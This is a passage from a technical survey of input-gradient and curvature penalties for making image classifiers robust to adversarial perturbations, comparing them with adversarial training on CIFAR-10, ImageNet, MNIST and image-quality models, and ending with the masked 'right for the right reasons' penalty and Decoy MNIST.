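For CIFAR-10, Finlay and Oberman trained 34-layer networks with a squared ℓ1 penalty. They attacked 1,000 randomly selected images with four methods, including the Boundary attack, which uses no gradients, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The table gives error rates, so lower is better. "Free" adversarial training reduces computation by reusing each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights, and m is the number of times it repeats each batch. The exact penalty uses double backpropagation.

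| Training method | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4.36% | 70.82% | 98.94% | 2.06 |
| PGD training at 2/255 | 6.17% | 16.80% | 53.90% | 10.82 |
| PGD training at 8/255 | 16.33% | 22.86% | 46.02% | 12.10 |
| Free adversarial training, m = 2 | 6.82% | 22.61% | 63.95% | 1.91 |
| Free adversarial training, m = 8 | 19.94% | 34.09% | 61.48% | 2.04 |
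| Exact penalty, λ = 1 | 12.62% | 33.95% | 80.37% | 9.89 |
| Finite differences, λ = 0.1 | 6.45% | 24.92% | 70.41% | 5.22 |
| Finite differences, λ = 1 | 9.02% | 18.47% | 58.69% | 5.15 |

Finlay and Oberman conclude that the penalty is competitive with adversarial training, which they describe as better by "about 5%" at both budgets. At 8/255, that figure fits only the network trained at 2/255, which is 4.8 points ahead of the penalized network despite facing attacks four times larger than those it trained on. The network trained at 8/255, the natural comparison at that budget, is 12.7 points ahead, but its clean error is 16.33% and it does worse than the penalized network at 2/255. The network trained at 2/255 beats the penalized network on clean images and at both budgets. The penalty's clear advantage is training time, which is less than half that of PGD training. Free adversarial training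 was faster still but somewhat less robust.

The finite-difference penalty also did much better than the exact penalty it approximates, with 58.69% error at 8/255 against 80.37%, and had a lower clean error. The result depends heavily on the step size h. The journal version of the Finlay and Oberman paper compares five values, and the figures for λ = 1 come from the best of them, h = 0.1. The error at 8/255 rises to 69.91% at h = 0.01 and to 83.86% at h = 1. Very small steps should reproduce the exact penalty, but at h = 0.0001 the clean error was 39.68%, about three times that of the exact version. Rounding error is a likely reason, because the method then divides a tiny difference between two losses by a tiny number.

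Finlay and Oberman's measurements suggest why the exact penalty did so badly. The penalized networks were trained with a squared ℓ2 penalty, and the measurements use the probability-gap loss. The average gradient length was 3.05 in the undefended network, 0.35 with finite differences at λ = 1, and 0.40 after PGD training at 8/255. The estimated error of the linear approximation for Euclidean perturbations of size 0.5 was 1.80, 0.02 and 0.02 respectively. With the exact penalty, the gradient length was 2.75 and the error was 1.31, so the penalty had barely reduced even the gradient. This may be because the penalty applies to the cross-entropy gradient, which a network can shrink by becoming more confident. It may also be because gradients that are small at the training images are not always small elsewhere. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient norms fell on the training images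 and rose on the test images as training went on.

The test with a gradient-free attack makes masking an unlikely explanation for the penalty's robustness, but the heuristic bound is weaker evidence. At 8/255, the upper bound on the finite-difference network's error was 55.30%, but the attacks produced an error of 58.69%, so the estimate of ω must have been too low. Finlay and Oberman also used randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives a statistical guarantee for the majority vote. At a Euclidean radius of 0.5, the certified error was 63% for the penalized network, 92% for the undefended one, and 57% and 43% for networks from two earlier studies of smoothing. This guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network on its own.

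The penalty gave more robustness to Euclidean attacks than PGD training did. With the squared ℓ2 penalty at λ = 1, the smallest successful perturbation had an average size of 0.81, compared with 0.12 for the undefended network and 0.74 after PGD training at 8/255. However, the penalized network had a clean error of 20.31%, and PGD training had used per-pixel attacks, not Euclidean ones.

On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman report top-5 error, which counts an answer as wrong only if the correct class is not among the network's five highest scores. The undefended network's error rose from 6.94% on clean images to 90.21% under attack at 2/255 and 98.94% at 8/255. With λ = 1, the corresponding errors were 10.26%, 52.79% and 95.93%. The penalty gave substantial protection at 2/255 but almost none at 8/255, even by this lenient measure. Training with the penalty took 33.9 hours on four consumer graphics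 cards, compared with 20.3 hours without it, an increase of about two-thirds, not the 50% the paper mentions. Finlay and Oberman lacked the resources for standard PGD training on ImageNet, so there is no direct comparison.

### Small budgets and large images

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about exact penalties. They trained many copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, some with exact ℓ1 or ℓ2 gradient penalties, some on a mixture of clean and one-step attacked images, and some with seven-step PGD, each at a range of strengths. All these methods produced nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. Networks with the same average gradient norm were almost equally vulnerable, whichever method had been used to train them. The choice between the ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties hardly mattered, because the two norms rose and fell together.

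The disagreement with Finlay and Oberman probably comes mostly from the budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3/255. Raising the budget to 8/255 multiplies the linear part of the damage by about 6 but the curvature part, which grows with the square of the budget, by about 39. A penalty that only shrinks the gradient can therefore match adversarial training at the smaller budget and fall far behind at the larger one.

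Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested their prediction that vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of input values. For a single neuron with d inputs and initial weights of about 1/√d, an attacker who changes every input by ε can shift the output by about d · ε/√d = ε√d. To isolate this effect in trained networks, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds inputs but no information. Gradient norms and vulnerability grew as predicted, while clean accuracy did not change. Clean accuracy began to fall only when PGD training was strong enough to nearly remove this growth.

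Large images are not necessarily a disadvantage, though. On a 12-class set of real photographs, networks trained with PGD on the full 256-pixel images achieved a better trade-off than those trained on shrunken copies.

### Penalizing curvature directly

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) regularized curvature directly in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. They first measured how adversarial training affects curvature by training ordinary networks for a few more passes on adversarial images. Curvature fell sharply, and so did the gap between accuracy under weak and strong attacks. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the original network classified 38.0% of images correctly under one-step FGSM but 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

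They assume that the loss is quadratic near the image and derive lower and upper bounds on the distance to the nearest error. For Euclidean attacks, the lower bound is the same as the one from Finlay and Oberman's inequality with ω(ε) = ½Cε². The upper bound falls as curvature rises, so high curvature limits how far away the nearest error can be, as well as weakening the guarantee. The two bounds coincide when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. In the adversarially trained network it nearly did, with an average alignment of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 before the extra training and about 0.02 for random directions.

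This alignment also makes a curvature penalty affordable, since there is no need to check all 3,072 input directions. Their penalty, CURE, compares the input gradient at the image with the gradient a short step away in the FGSM direction z:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

The CURE penalty depends on how much the gradient changes, not on its size. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied CURE to already trained networks for 20 passes through the data and tested them with 20-step PGD at 8/255. The smaller of their two CIFAR-10 networks classified 36.3% of attacked images correctly, against 43.7% with adversarial training. The larger one scored 41.4%, against 45.8%. With ordinary training, both networks scored 0.0%. A gradient-free attack was less effective than PGD on the larger network, leaving it with 44.5% accuracy. Gradient masking would produce the opposite result.

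Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalized the error of the linear approximation across the whole budget. For each image they define

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + v) − ℓ(x) − v · ∇ℓ(x)|,

which is like ω for a single image, except that it counts errors in both directions. They found that it shows when adversarial training has gone wrong. Training with one or two PGD steps gave values of around 10, and their strongest attack reduced these networks to 0.0% accuracy. With four or more steps, the values were around 0.1 and accuracy under the same attack was about 46%.

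Their training method, the local linearity regularizer (LLR), searches for the perturbation at which the linear approximation is worst, then penalizes both the error γ and the change that the gradient predicts at that point. Qin and colleagues argue that, for cross-entropy, γ alone approximately limits the gradient term, because the loss cannot be steep without also being curved. In their experiments, penalizing γ alone gave robust networks, but including the gradient term worked better on ImageNet.

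LLR still needs an inner search, but a much shorter one than PGD training. On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR with two search steps classified 47.0% of attacked images and 72.7% of clean ones correctly, against 39.7% and 69.2% for adversarial training with 30 steps. Training on 128 TPU cores took 7 hours with LLR and 36 with adversarial training. At 16/255, accuracy under attack was only about 6% for both methods, and LLR's clean accuracy was lower, at 51.2% against 64.1%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the paper's best LLR network scored 52.8% under attack, against 49.8% for the paper's own adversarially trained network and 45.5% for its own version of CURE. All three used a smooth activation function.

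Results from AutoAttack, which came out the following year, support these rankings. Croce and Hein report that it lowered the robust accuracy of the larger CURE network from 41.4% to 38.5% and that of the smaller one from 36.3% to 33.7%. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.0% to 44.0%. Qin and colleagues' network stayed at 52.8%, but they had already tested it with an attack that needed far more computation than usual. The CURE networks' robustness was therefore mostly real, but still below that of adversarial training. A penalty that covers the whole perturbation budget could do better than the PGD training of the time.

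### Developments since 2020

Researchers have since used local linearity mostly to reduce the compute needed for adversarial training, rather than to replace it. One-step FGSM training takes little compute but is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to stronger attacks collapses within a single pass through the data. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) adds a penalty on the error of the linear approximation to prevent this. Experiments in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) suggest that high local linearity may be enough to prevent the collapse but is not necessary.

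Other work builds low curvature into the network. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) does so through the choice of activation function. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives an upper bound on a whole network's curvature from bounds on its layers and penalizes that bound during training. Because the bound is proven, unlike Finlay and Oberman's sampled estimate, it can certify a radius within which the network's prediction will not change.

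*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, favours lowering curvature indirectly because explicitly penalizing the input gradient still takes so much extra computation.

Recent papers still use first-order arguments. *DeepDefense* (2025) trains the input gradient to point along the input image, so that perturbations at right angles to the image do not change the loss to first order. This does not establish what happens under larger perturbations, where curvature matters. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the PGD search with a penalty based on a local expansion of the network, which requires only one forward and one backward pass per gradient computation. The expansion describes only the linear piece of the network around the image, whereas PGD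 can follow the loss into neighbouring pieces.

The plain gradient-norm penalty has become competitive again on networks with smooth activation functions, whose gradients vary continuously. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* reports that an ℓ1 penalty on such networks comes close to the best adversarial training, even though the networks are trained without perturbed images.

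## Gradient-norm training of ImageNet transformers

In 2024, Adrián Rodríguez-Muñoz, Tongzhou Wang and Antonio Torralba tested the gradient-norm penalty on a modern ImageNet classifier in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. The classifier's robust accuracy came within five percentage points of that achieved with adversarial training. They attribute much of the penalty's earlier poor performance to ReLU, the activation function in most older networks.

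### The network and the loss

The network was a Swin-B, the "base" size of the Swin Transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and repeatedly updates its description of each patch using those of other patches. A Swin Transformer restricts each update to patches within the same window and shifts the windows from layer to layer. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started from a network that already classified ImageNet's 1,000 classes well and trained it for 100 more passes through the data. This took about a week on eight graphics cards, and they estimate that starting from scratch would have taken three weeks.

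Their loss is

0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁,

where L is the cross-entropy, ε is 4/255 and σ is 0.225. The σ is there because the program divides pixel values by roughly this number before they enter the network, so a brightness change of ε reaches the network as a change of ε/σ. The product of ε/σ and the ℓ1 norm is the first-order estimate of how much an attack with a budget of 4/255 raises the loss.

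With equal weights, the expression would be proportional to the linear estimate of the cross-entropy on an attacked image, with the unsquared penalty that Finlay and Oberman derive for a hard budget. Weights of 0.8 and 1.2 make the penalty 1.5 times as strong relative to the cross-entropy, as if the budget were 6/255. This may partly compensate for the curvature that a linear estimate leaves out.

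Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues computed the penalty exactly, using double backpropagation, and only on images without adversarial perturbations. They still applied common ImageNet augmentations, such as colour shifts, random erasing and blending two images.

### Accuracy at small and large budgets

The table gives each Swin-B network's accuracy (%) on clean images and under AutoAttack. Adversarial training used three PGD steps (PGD-3) at 4/255 and started from a network already trained normally on ImageNet classification.

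| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training (PGD-3) | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At 4/255, the penalized network reached 92% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, and both lost about seven percentage points of clean accuracy. Even allowing for differences in networks and attacks, this is much better than Finlay and Oberman's result on the same dataset. At 2/255, their penalized network had the correct class among its top five predictions for 47% of attacked images, while the Swin-B network's top prediction was correct for 66%.

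The gap to adversarial training shrinks from 4.5 points at 4/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 0.4 at 1/255, as expected from the first-order argument. However, the adversarially trained network was trained only at 4/255, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that training it at a smaller budget might have widened the gap at that budget.

They also tested both networks with 100-step PGD attacks at budgets up to 32/255. The adversarially trained network's lead in accuracy grew with the budget but stayed below ten percentage points. At budgets below 12/255, the penalized network still classified roughly 10% or more of the images correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

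A stronger penalty makes the network slightly more robust. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowering the cross-entropy weight from 0.8 to 0.6 increased accuracy under AutoAttack to 52.48% and reduced clean accuracy to about 76.2%. This narrowed the gap at 4/255 to 3.6 points, but the penalized network lost its small lead on clean images. To save computation, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the original penalized network for 30 more passes instead of starting from scratch, so some of the gain may come from the longer training.

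### Computation per batch

Normal training takes two passes through the network for each batch, one forward and one backward. Each PGD step adds two more, so adversarial training with three steps takes eight. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes for training with the gradient-norm penalty, because it requires double backpropagation.

Their timings agree closely with these counts. On eight V100 graphics cards, a batch took 0.75 seconds with normal training, 1.85 with the penalty and 2.94 with PGD-3 adversarial training. Training with the penalty took 63% as long as adversarial training. The network with the weight of 1.4 trained for 130 passes through the data instead of 100, which raises that figure to about 82%.

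One-step adversarial training needs only four passes per batch, which would make it faster than the penalty. But when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried it on the same architecture, it suffered catastrophic overfitting, which the penalized network never did. Just before the collapse, at about epoch 43, it was 0.8 points less robust than the penalized network under ten-step PGD. By epoch 57 it classified 52% of FGSM images correctly but only 9.78% of 100-step PGD images.

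### Why the activation function matters

An activation function is the nonlinear operation that a network applies to each unit's value between layers. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. GeLU and SiLU have a similar shape, but their slopes change gradually. Modern vision transformers mostly use smooth functions like these.

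To measure the effect, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network with ReLUs, because it takes less computation to train than a transformer. They replaced every ReLU with GeLU in one copy and with SiLU in another. This reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they retrained both copies for three passes through the data and gave the ReLU version the same three passes. They then trained each version for 50 passes, once with the gradient-norm penalty and once with PGD-3. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

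| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: attacked | PGD-3: clean | PGD-3: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the gradient-norm penalty but by only one point with adversarial training. With either smooth activation function, the penalized network came within three points of the adversarially trained one.

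A single ReLU shows why a kink causes trouble. Suppose the loss contains the term 10 · ReLU(x − t), where x is an input and t is a trainable threshold, currently 0.9. At x = 0.8 the ReLU is off, so the slope and the penalty are both zero, although an attacker who raises x by more than 0.1 reaches a slope of 10. At x = 1 the ReLU is on and the slope is 10. The slope stays at 10 if t moves slightly, so the derivative of the penalty with respect to t is zero. The penalty therefore doesn't push t upward, even though raising t above 1 would remove the slope.

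With GeLU in place of ReLU, the slope is 4.2 at x = 0.8 and 5.8 at x = 1, and both slopes fall smoothly as t rises. The penalty is sensitive to the steep region from either side, and its derivative gives the direction in which to move the threshold.

A ReLU network contains a huge number of units that switch on or off. Double backpropagation treats the on-off pattern as fixed, so it can reduce the input gradient only by changing weights along the paths that are currently on. Each update may flip some units, making the input gradient jump in a way the update did not account for. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue that because the input gradient of a ReLU network is not differentiable, gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce a penalty on it.

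This would also help explain Finlay and Oberman's puzzling result that a finite-difference approximation worked better than the exact penalty. A finite step can cross a crease, so the approximation is affected by the change in slope on the other side, while the exact derivative at a point is not.

The ResNet experiment shows that the activation function matters a great deal, but it does not isolate this mechanism. It also used the same penalty strength for all three functions, and a ReLU network might have kept far more clean accuracy under a weaker penalty. In Finlay and Oberman's experiments on CIFAR-10, an exact penalty halved the error of a piecewise-linear network at 2/255. It seems that the penalty can still help a ReLU network, but that ReLU prevents training at the strength needed to match adversarial training.

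### The optimizer and the start of training

The penalty is large when training begins. The average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient was 3,892 for a normally trained Swin-B and 37 for an adversarially trained one. If these norms refer to pixel values between 0 and 1, the penalty term starts at about 73, and otherwise it starts higher. A network that guesses at random among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of 6.9.

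Plain gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the size of the derivative, so a term this large can wreck the network within a few updates. Adam, an adaptive optimizer, keeps the steps moderate by dividing each weight's step by a running estimate of the recent size of that weight's derivatives. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that training crashed even with smooth activations when they used a non-adaptive optimizer or too high a learning rate, though they give no figures. They suggest this may be another reason earlier work on the penalty was inconclusive.

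They also emphasize starting with a learning rate of 0.00001, which is low compared with the peak of 0.000625 but ten times the starting rate in the recipe they used for adversarial training. They also halved the peak learning rate and gradually increased the weight of the penalty over the first five passes through the data, and these changes may matter as much.

### Checks for gradient masking

The normally trained ResNet-50 illustrates gradient masking on ImageNet. Ten-step PGD failed on 0.25% of the images, and on those the gradient's average ℓ1 norm was 0.03, compared with 3,021 on the rest. AutoAttack, which does not depend on the cross-entropy alone, reduced the same network's accuracy to 0.00%. The images that survived PGD probably did so only because their gradients had vanished.

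Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several checks on the penalized Swin-B:

- They added two more attacks to the AutoAttack set, one of which uses a different loss from cross-entropy. This reduced accuracy by only 0.08 points.
- They doubled the number of steps in every attack except the gradient-free Square Attack, which already made 5,000 queries per image. Accuracy fell by 0.02 points.
- They attacked the network with images computed on the adversarially trained Swin-B. It classified 63.59% of these transferred images correctly, against 54% under a white-box attack of the same kind, 100-step PGD. Masking would tend to reverse this order.
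- They increased the budget and the number of PGD steps. Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew, and it levelled off as the steps increased.

The transfer test is weaker evidence than it looks, because Roth and colleagues found that attacks computed on adversarially trained networks transfer badly. The small differences between AutoAttack, its longer version and its extended version are better evidence, because these suites include attacks with other losses and one that uses no gradients.

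AutoAttack is still only a minimum test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, includes a CIFAR-10 network with operations added after adversarial training. It has an accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack that works around the awkward gradients of those operations. The penalized Swin-B has no such operations, so there is less reason to expect a similar drop.

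### Where the remaining gap comes from

The exact penalty has no curvature term, but the loss of the penalized Swin-B still had very little curvature. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the greatest curvature of the loss in any direction at 3,200 unaltered images. It averaged 0.79 for the penalized network and 0.75 for the adversarially trained one, compared with roughly a million for the normally trained one. The average ℓ2 norm of the gradient was 0.31 for both robust networks and 28.7 for the normal one. Smooth activations probably explain part of the low curvature, because a smooth network cannot easily have a steep slope right next to a flat point.

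The two robust networks differ more as the input moves away from the image. For random perturbations of up to 4/255 per pixel, the linear approximation's error was about 2.3 times as large in the penalized network as in the adversarially trained one. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then moved 1,000 images step by step towards their attacked versions. The gradient norms were similar at the start, but both the gradient and the curvature rose faster in the penalized network. The adversarially trained network had a higher loss very close to the image and a lower one further out. The researchers suggest that the penalized network may have overfitted to the unaltered images.

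Applying the penalty at perturbed images improved robustness only slightly. Ten more passes with random noise added to the images raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.66% to 52.04%. Starting from the adversarially trained network, one pass with the penalty applied to PGD images raised AutoAttack accuracy from 56.12% to 56.49% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.20% to 76.62%.

The adversarially trained network's gradients also contained many more entries close to zero, almost all of them in the green colour channel. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried to imitate this by doubling the penalty on green, but that slightly reduced both clean and robust accuracy. They had more success with a different loss term that trains gradients to follow the edges in the image, although it gave less robustness than the gradient-norm penalty.

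### Stronger adversarial training on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Adversarial training has improved a great deal with scale. The adversarially trained Swin-L, a larger version of the same architecture, reached 59.56% under AutoAttack at 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) raised the record to 71.0% with a billion-parameter vision transformer trained on more than a billion captioned web images. The largest earlier adversarially trained networks had about 200 million parameters.

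This 71.0% is almost 20 points above the penalized Swin-B's result, but most of the difference may come from scale. A fair test would require training an equally large network on the same images with the gradient penalty.

Wang and colleagues also reduced the computation that adversarial training needs, which weakens the penalty's main advantage. They first trained on images shrunk to 112 pixels per side with one-step attacks, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. In tests with a smaller transformer, shrinking the images cut the computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy under 20-step PGD by 2.0 points. Using three attack steps instead of one in the first stage doubled the computation, but robust accuracy stayed at 52.5%.

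The 63% figure for the gradient-norm penalty assumes that adversarial training uses three-step attacks on full-size images throughout. Training on smaller images could speed up the penalty too. But if one-step attacks are enough for most of the training, adversarial training needs only four passes per batch during that part, compared with the penalty's five. The short final stage of stronger attacks may also make catastrophic overfitting less of a concern, because it can restore some of the robustness that one-step training lacks.

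The choice of baseline also matters on CIFAR-10. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a small network, PreActResNet-18, and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255. The version trained with the penalty classified 77.74% of clean images and 39.60% of attacked ones correctly. Their adversarially trained version scored 69.81% and 42.05%, so the penalty appears to trade a little robustness for much better clean accuracy. However, RobustBench lists a network of the same architecture, trained with a fast one-step method, that beats the penalized one on both measures, with 83.34% and 43.21%. Another, trained with 100 million additional synthetic images, scores 87.35% and 58.50%.

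Researchers still mostly use adversarial training when they need a robust ImageNet classifier. For example, all four main networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were adversarially trained at 4/255. No one seems to have independently replicated the Swin-B result yet. The accuracies are also reported without their variation between training runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

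### A penalty without input gradients

In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (August 2026), Tiana Johnson and Donsub Rim penalize a network's response along a few sensitive directions, which they identify from the ReLUs during the forward pass. Their method never computes an input gradient, so it avoids the difficulty of differentiating one through ReLUs.

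The construction uses the fact that setting the negative entries of a list of numbers to zero, as ReLU does, is the same as subtracting the list's component along one direction, its negative part scaled to length one. For the list (2, −3, −4), that direction is (0, −0.6, −0.8). The component along it is 5, and subtracting 5 times the direction leaves (2, 0, 0). Rewriting every ReLU layer this way turns the network into a fixed linear map plus a correction that depends on the input. The correction involves no more directions than there are ReLU layers. In the digit classifier that Johnson and Rim used, that meant at most seven directions in a space of 784 pixels.

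During training, the program takes the negative values that each ReLU layer set to zero and passes them through the remaining layers without their ReLUs. This gives a shift in the ten class scores. The program multiplies the shift by a random number between −1 and 1, adds it to the network's actual scores, and computes the cross-entropy against the class that the network had predicted. The penalty is the sum of these cross-entropies over the layers, so the network learns to keep its prediction when its scores move in these directions.

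Johnson and Rim tested whether the seven directions matter to real attacks. AutoAttack fooled an undefended MNIST network on 28.01% of digits when the perturbation's Euclidean length could be up to 10% of the image's. When they removed the part of each perturbation that lay along the seven directions, the success rate fell to 9.20%. Removing the part along seven random directions reduced it only to 25.42%.

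An epoch of training took 12.7 seconds, about as long as an epoch of adversarial training with 2.8 PGD steps. That is 8.7 times faster than training with 40 steps, a common choice on MNIST, but only about 5% faster than training with three. One-step methods are even faster. The table compares accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbation budgets given as a fraction of the image's Euclidean norm. The penalized network and both adversarially trained networks have about the same clean accuracy as the undefended network, between 99.4% and 99.6%.

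| Budget | Undefended | Penalized | PGD, 3 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 2% | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 5% | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
| 10% | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 15% | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

Johnson and Rim emphasize that the method matches adversarial training at budgets up to 2%, where perturbations remain hard to see, but attacks that small do little damage even without a defense. At 2%, the undefended network classifies 98.63% of the digits correctly, and the penalty improves on it by 34 digits out of 10,000. At 10% and 15%, the penalty gives real protection, though clearly less than adversarial training.

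The penalized network does worse under per-pixel attacks. With pixel brightness from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.1, it scored 70.05%, compared with 88.67% after 40-step training and 25.00% without a defence. At a budget of 0.15, the penalized network scored 12.57% and the 40-step network 47.76%. None of the networks was trained on per-pixel attacks, and Johnson and Rim point out that a per-pixel budget allows perturbations with a much larger Euclidean norm. They attribute the method's weakness at large budgets to the expansion being local. They tested the method only on MNIST and make no claim about larger images.

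Gradient masking seems unlikely to explain the protection, because white-box attacks were more effective than transferred ones. At a budget of 7.5%, the penalized network classified 94.94% of digits correctly under white-box attack and 97.28% when the attacks came from a second network trained in the same way. Adversarial images computed on the undefended network reduced accuracy even less.

### Image-quality models

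The gradient-norm penalty also applies to networks that return a number instead of a class. Image-quality models rate how good a picture looks, and developers use them to compare compression or enhancement methods. An attacker can add small perturbations that raise the rating without improving the picture. *Robustness as Architecture* (Meleshin, Chistyakova et al., 2025) compares several defences for such a model.

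Adversarial training is difficult here because the attacked images have no ratings. A perturbed photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but its quality may have changed, so the trainer has to estimate a new rating. The gradient-norm penalty needs only the original images and their ratings.

The table gives results for one model. Rank correlation measures how well the model's ordering of images agrees with people's. Gain is how much the attack raised the model's rating, so a lower gain is better for the defender.

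| Training | Rank correlation | Gain from attack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.926 | 0.409 | 100.7 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 0.904 | 0.265 | 229.6 |
| Adversarial training | 0.855 | −0.209 | 183.7 |
| Norm-preserving layer | 0.923 | 0.289 | 181.8 |

The penalty cut the attacker's gain by about a third with a small loss of accuracy. After adversarial training, the attack lowered the ratings it was meant to raise, but the model's ratings also agreed much less with people's. Meleshin and colleagues propose inserting a layer that does not amplify perturbations. This resisted the attack nearly as well as the penalty did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

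The penalty was also the slowest of these methods to train. It took 2.3 times as long as normal training, close to the ratio of 2.5 for the Swin-B network. Adversarial training took only 1.8 times as long as normal training, which suggests that it used very few attack steps. The penalty is faster than adversarial training only when the attacks take several steps.

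## The "right for the right reasons" penalty on annotated features

The penalties described so far treat every input feature alike, so they cannot single out a misleading one, such as the asthma record in the pneumonia model. In the method introduced by *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), a person marks the features that should not matter for a given example, and the training penalty shrinks the input gradient on those features only.

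### The loss and the mask

The loss for this masked gradient penalty has three parts:

−Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The index n runs over the examples, k over the classes and j over the input features. The first part is the usual cross-entropy, where ŷₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the second part, which is new, Aₙⱼ is 1 if a person has marked feature j as irrelevant for example n and 0 otherwise, so unmarked features drop out of the sum. The third part is ordinary weight decay on the weights θ. Ross and colleagues call the three parts "right answers", "right reasons" and "regular".

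The second part uses the gradient of the log-probabilities summed over all classes. Ross and colleagues found this slightly more stable than using the predicted class alone. Summing also prevents a network from lowering the penalty just by becoming more confident, because with two classes it changes the multiplier from 1 − p to 2p − 1.

Suppose that x₂ is the confound in the two-pixel score 3x₁ − 4x₂. At the input (1, 0.25), p is 0.88, the mask is (0, 1), and the penalty before multiplying by λ₁ is (0.76 × 4)², or about 9.3. Dividing only the weight on x₂ by ten lowers the penalty to 0.13 and the cross-entropy from 0.13 to 0.05. Dividing both weights by ten would lower the penalty further but raise the cross-entropy to 0.60. Together, the mask and the cross-entropy therefore favour removing the confound over weakening the whole model.

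If the mask is all zeros, the penalty disappears. If it is all ones, the penalty applies uniformly to the whole input gradient, and replacing the summed log-probability with the log-probability of the correct class gives Drucker and Le Cun's original penalty. The summed log-probability is −K times the uniform-label loss that Ross and Doshi-Velez later used in their human study, where K is the number of classes, so its squared gradient is K² times larger. With ten classes, a λ₁ of 1,000 here is equivalent to a weight of 100,000 on the later penalty.

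Ross and colleagues decided against the opposite approach of enlarging the gradient on relevant features, for two reasons. Even a relevant feature should often have a small gradient when the example is far from the decision boundary. Also, nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be, whereas the target for an irrelevant feature is zero.

The mask can differ between examples, which matters when a feature is relevant only in some contexts. The penalty is soft, so a network can still use a marked feature if the evidence for it is strong. Ross and colleagues preferred a soft penalty to deleting marked features because human annotations may be imprecise.

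The method needs an explanation of every annotated example on every pass through the data, so explanations have to be fast to compute. Ross and colleagues compared input gradients with LIME, a popular tool that alters an input many times and fits a linear model to the changes in the prediction. On a laptop, explaining one digit image took 1.54 seconds with LIME and 0.000045 seconds with the gradient. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, LIME would take more than 25 hours per pass and the gradient less than three seconds.

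### Decoy MNIST

The main experiment adds a confound to MNIST. Every image gets a 4 by 4 pixel grey swatch in a randomly chosen corner. In the training images, the shade of the swatch is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so a 0 comes with a white swatch (255) and a 7 with a dark grey one (80). A network can learn the label from the swatch without using the digit. In the test images the shades are random, so the swatch carries no information about the label.

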